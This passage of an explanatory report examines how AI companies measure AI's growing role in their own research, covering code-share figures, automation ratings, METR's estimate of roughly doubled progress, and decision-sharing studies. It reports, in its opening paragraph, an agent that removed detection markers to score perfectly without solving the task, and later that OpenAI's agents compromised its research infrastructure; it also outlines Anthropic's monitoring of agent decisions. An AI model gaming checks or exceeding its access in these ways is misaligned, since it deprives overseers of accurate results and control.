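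Giving a system access to the test carries a similar risk. *The Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Sakana AI, one of the laboratories that built the system, describes such a case. The researchers wanted the agent to stop falsely claiming that it had used tools, so they put markers in its output to detect these claims. One version of the agent removed the markers and got a perfect score without solving the problem. The researchers could see this because they had kept a record of every change to the code. If the agent had learned the same shortcut through training, the change would have been in its weights, and a record of code changes would not have shown it.

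## What AI companies measure about their own automation

Researchers chose the tests in those experiments, but AI companies can also measure real work. Their staff use AI models every day to build the next ones, and the companies can count what the models do. These counts cover far more work than any benchmark. However, the companies define the measures themselves and often use their own models to rate the results.

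In May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, reports that Claude "led" about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude also wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's report on Anthropic's October securities filing. None of these figures measures how fast the research is going or how many people it needs.

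### Who writes the code

The May figure is the share of lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. People typed less than 20 per cent of the lines, because the tracing misses some of Claude's code and other programs generated some of the rest. Anthropic's leaders had already put Claude's share at 90 per cent or more by including scripts and experimental code. If the October filing also included such code, some of the rise since May comes from a change in what Anthropic counted.

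In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Infobae puts the figure at more than 45 times for the third quarter. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it reflects the quantity of code, not its quality.

Some of this code does maintenance that engineers used to do. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. In another case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a short description of the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to a debugging option, reproduced them and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or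 three days. Anthropic chose these examples, so they are better evidence that Claude can do such work than of how often it succeeds.

### What "led" means

Anthropic's figure for work led by Claude uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that listed more than sixty AI research tasks and rated how far AI had automated each. The scale runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works entirely on its own. "Led" means level 4, where AI does most of a task from a high-level request and people only supervise.

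IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic produced the rating. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 542 entries, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then assigned the levels. More than 90 per cent of the work reached at least the level at which people and AI collaborate, but none reached level 5.

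A separate rater is a sensible precaution, but two Claude models may miss the same things. If staff corrected an agent in conversation and nobody wrote it down, neither model could account for it. The result also depends on how the index divides and weights the work. For example, if it had five equally weighted entries for kinds of debugging and one for choosing research projects, progress in debugging would count five times as much.

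People can supervise agents without reading everything the agents do. Anthropic runs safety checks on its agents, separate from any checks by the engineers using them. In August, software blocked about 0.002 per cent of more than a billion agent decisions, or at least 20,000 of them. Other software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and only the 50 or so most urgent go to people.

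### One team and four quantities

An invented example shows how the share of code AI writes, the share of work it leads, the team's speed and the need for people can all differ. Suppose a team has ten engineers, each working 40 hours a week. Each change to the code takes six hours to write and two hours for a colleague to review, so the team completes 400 / 8 = 50 changes a week.

AI then starts writing 90 per cent of the changes, all of them the same size as before. An engineer spends half an hour giving instructions for each of these, and a person still reviews every change for two hours. The average change now takes

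0.9 × (0.5 + 2) + 0.1 × (6 + 2) = 3.05 hours

of human time, and the team completes 400 / 3.05, or about 131 changes a week. Review used to take a quarter of the engineers' time and now takes about two-thirds. Even if AI wrote every change instantly and without instructions, the team could not approve more than 200 a week.

Research may speed up by less than coding does. If a four-week project used to consist of two weeks of coding and two weeks of waiting for training runs, the coding now takes about 0.8 weeks but the waiting still takes two, so the whole project takes about 2.8 weeks.

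| Quantity | In this example |
|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | 90% |
| Share of work that AI leads | Anywhere from none to 90%, depending on whether a two-hour review counts as supervision |
| Speed | 2.6 times as many changes a week, but projects finish only 1.4 times as fast |
| Need for people | Ten engineers for 131 changes a week, or four for the original 50 |

Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. Claude now checks proposed changes too. Anthropic tested this tool on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that later caused incidents on its website.

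### How much faster the research is going

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In a survey by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, participants typically reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Anthropic's staff also use Claude for work they would otherwise have skipped, such as clearing up old code.

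Kwa, of METR, argued in July that the eightfold rise in code implied that individual researchers had become more than twice as productive. Suppose research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and each used to take half of a researcher's time. If code then took no time, the researcher could do at most twice as much of the other work, and would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that extra code can replace some of the other work, for instance by letting researchers try out an idea instead of debating it. But the argument depends on the extra code being worth writing, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's argument.

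Anthropic's public risk report in August described AI's effect on the pace of its research as large, but less than a doubling. A private version, which METR read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was a factor just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

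That review was part of a wider assessment, for which METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

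This estimate draws on a company index of benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate therefore has some of the weaknesses of benchmarks, including that models now score so highly on many of them that there is little room for further gains. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

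METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. At twice the old rate, Anthropic makes an extra year of progress each year, of which AI would account for 0.8 of a year and other causes for 0.2. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR's judgement is still more credible than the company's own claims, because METR took no payment and saw the private data. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor measures such as its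 index.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step during research. This is closer to choosing goals than writing code is, although the researcher had already chosen the problem. The company found 129 moments in sessions from January to March 2026 when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It gave each model only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, with access to the session's outcome, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done.

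Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice in 51 per cent of 129 cases. Mythos Preview, its best model in April 2026, did so in 64 per cent, or 17 more cases. This is good evidence that the newer model makes better suggestions when a session is about to go wrong.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the 64 per cent does not show that Claude generally chooses better than a researcher. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If researchers choose well nine times in ten, and Mythos Preview matches that 20 per cent on those occasions, its suggestion would be better in 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 64, or about 24 per cent of cases. A researcher would gain from asking Claude, but would need to recognise which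 suggestions to follow, because handing over every decision would probably replace some good choices with worse ones.

### Who still makes the decisions

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. This measures how long agents ran, and an agent may spend five hours on something a person would finish in one. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* says the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

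OpenAI also rated how well agents did the tasks that researchers gave them. Over six months, agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May. The two results aren't comparable, because Anthropic counted a session as a success only if Claude needed no corrections, while OpenAI also counted successes that people had helped with. Both companies used an AI system to do the rating.

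Very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produced was high-level planning. This is weak evidence about who plans, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines. OpenAI also states directly that people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. These decisions can outweigh any gain in speed. For example, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in July on the latest models it intended to release, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

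Staff at these companies are also unusually good at using AI and can often use models before anyone else. Other organisations may get less from the same models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 test in which six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted some of Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and separate planning, such as what to build and when it is finished, from execution, such as which files to change. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80 per cent of the execution decisions.

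Every decision counts equally in these percentages, so choosing a product's purpose could count the same as choosing one of its features. The study also left out sessions that ran without a person, which make up a substantial share of use. Including them would presumably raise Claude's share of both kinds of decision.

People who understood the task got more from Claude. Each request from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. A session counted as a verified success if the model judged that the person had achieved their aim and there was firm evidence, such as a passed test. Novices reached this standard in 15 per cent of sessions, and people with at least intermediate knowledge in 28 to 33 per cent. The same model rated both expertise and success, which could exaggerate the connection if confident, precise requests raised both ratings.

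Expertise here meant knowledge of the task, which didn't have to include programming. In sessions that produced code, the verified success rate was 34 per cent for people in software jobs and 29 per cent for everyone else. A company could therefore need fewer engineers but still need people who know what the software should do. The shop's manager, who knows when a customer deserves a refund, might direct Claude's changes to the assistant without being able to read the code.
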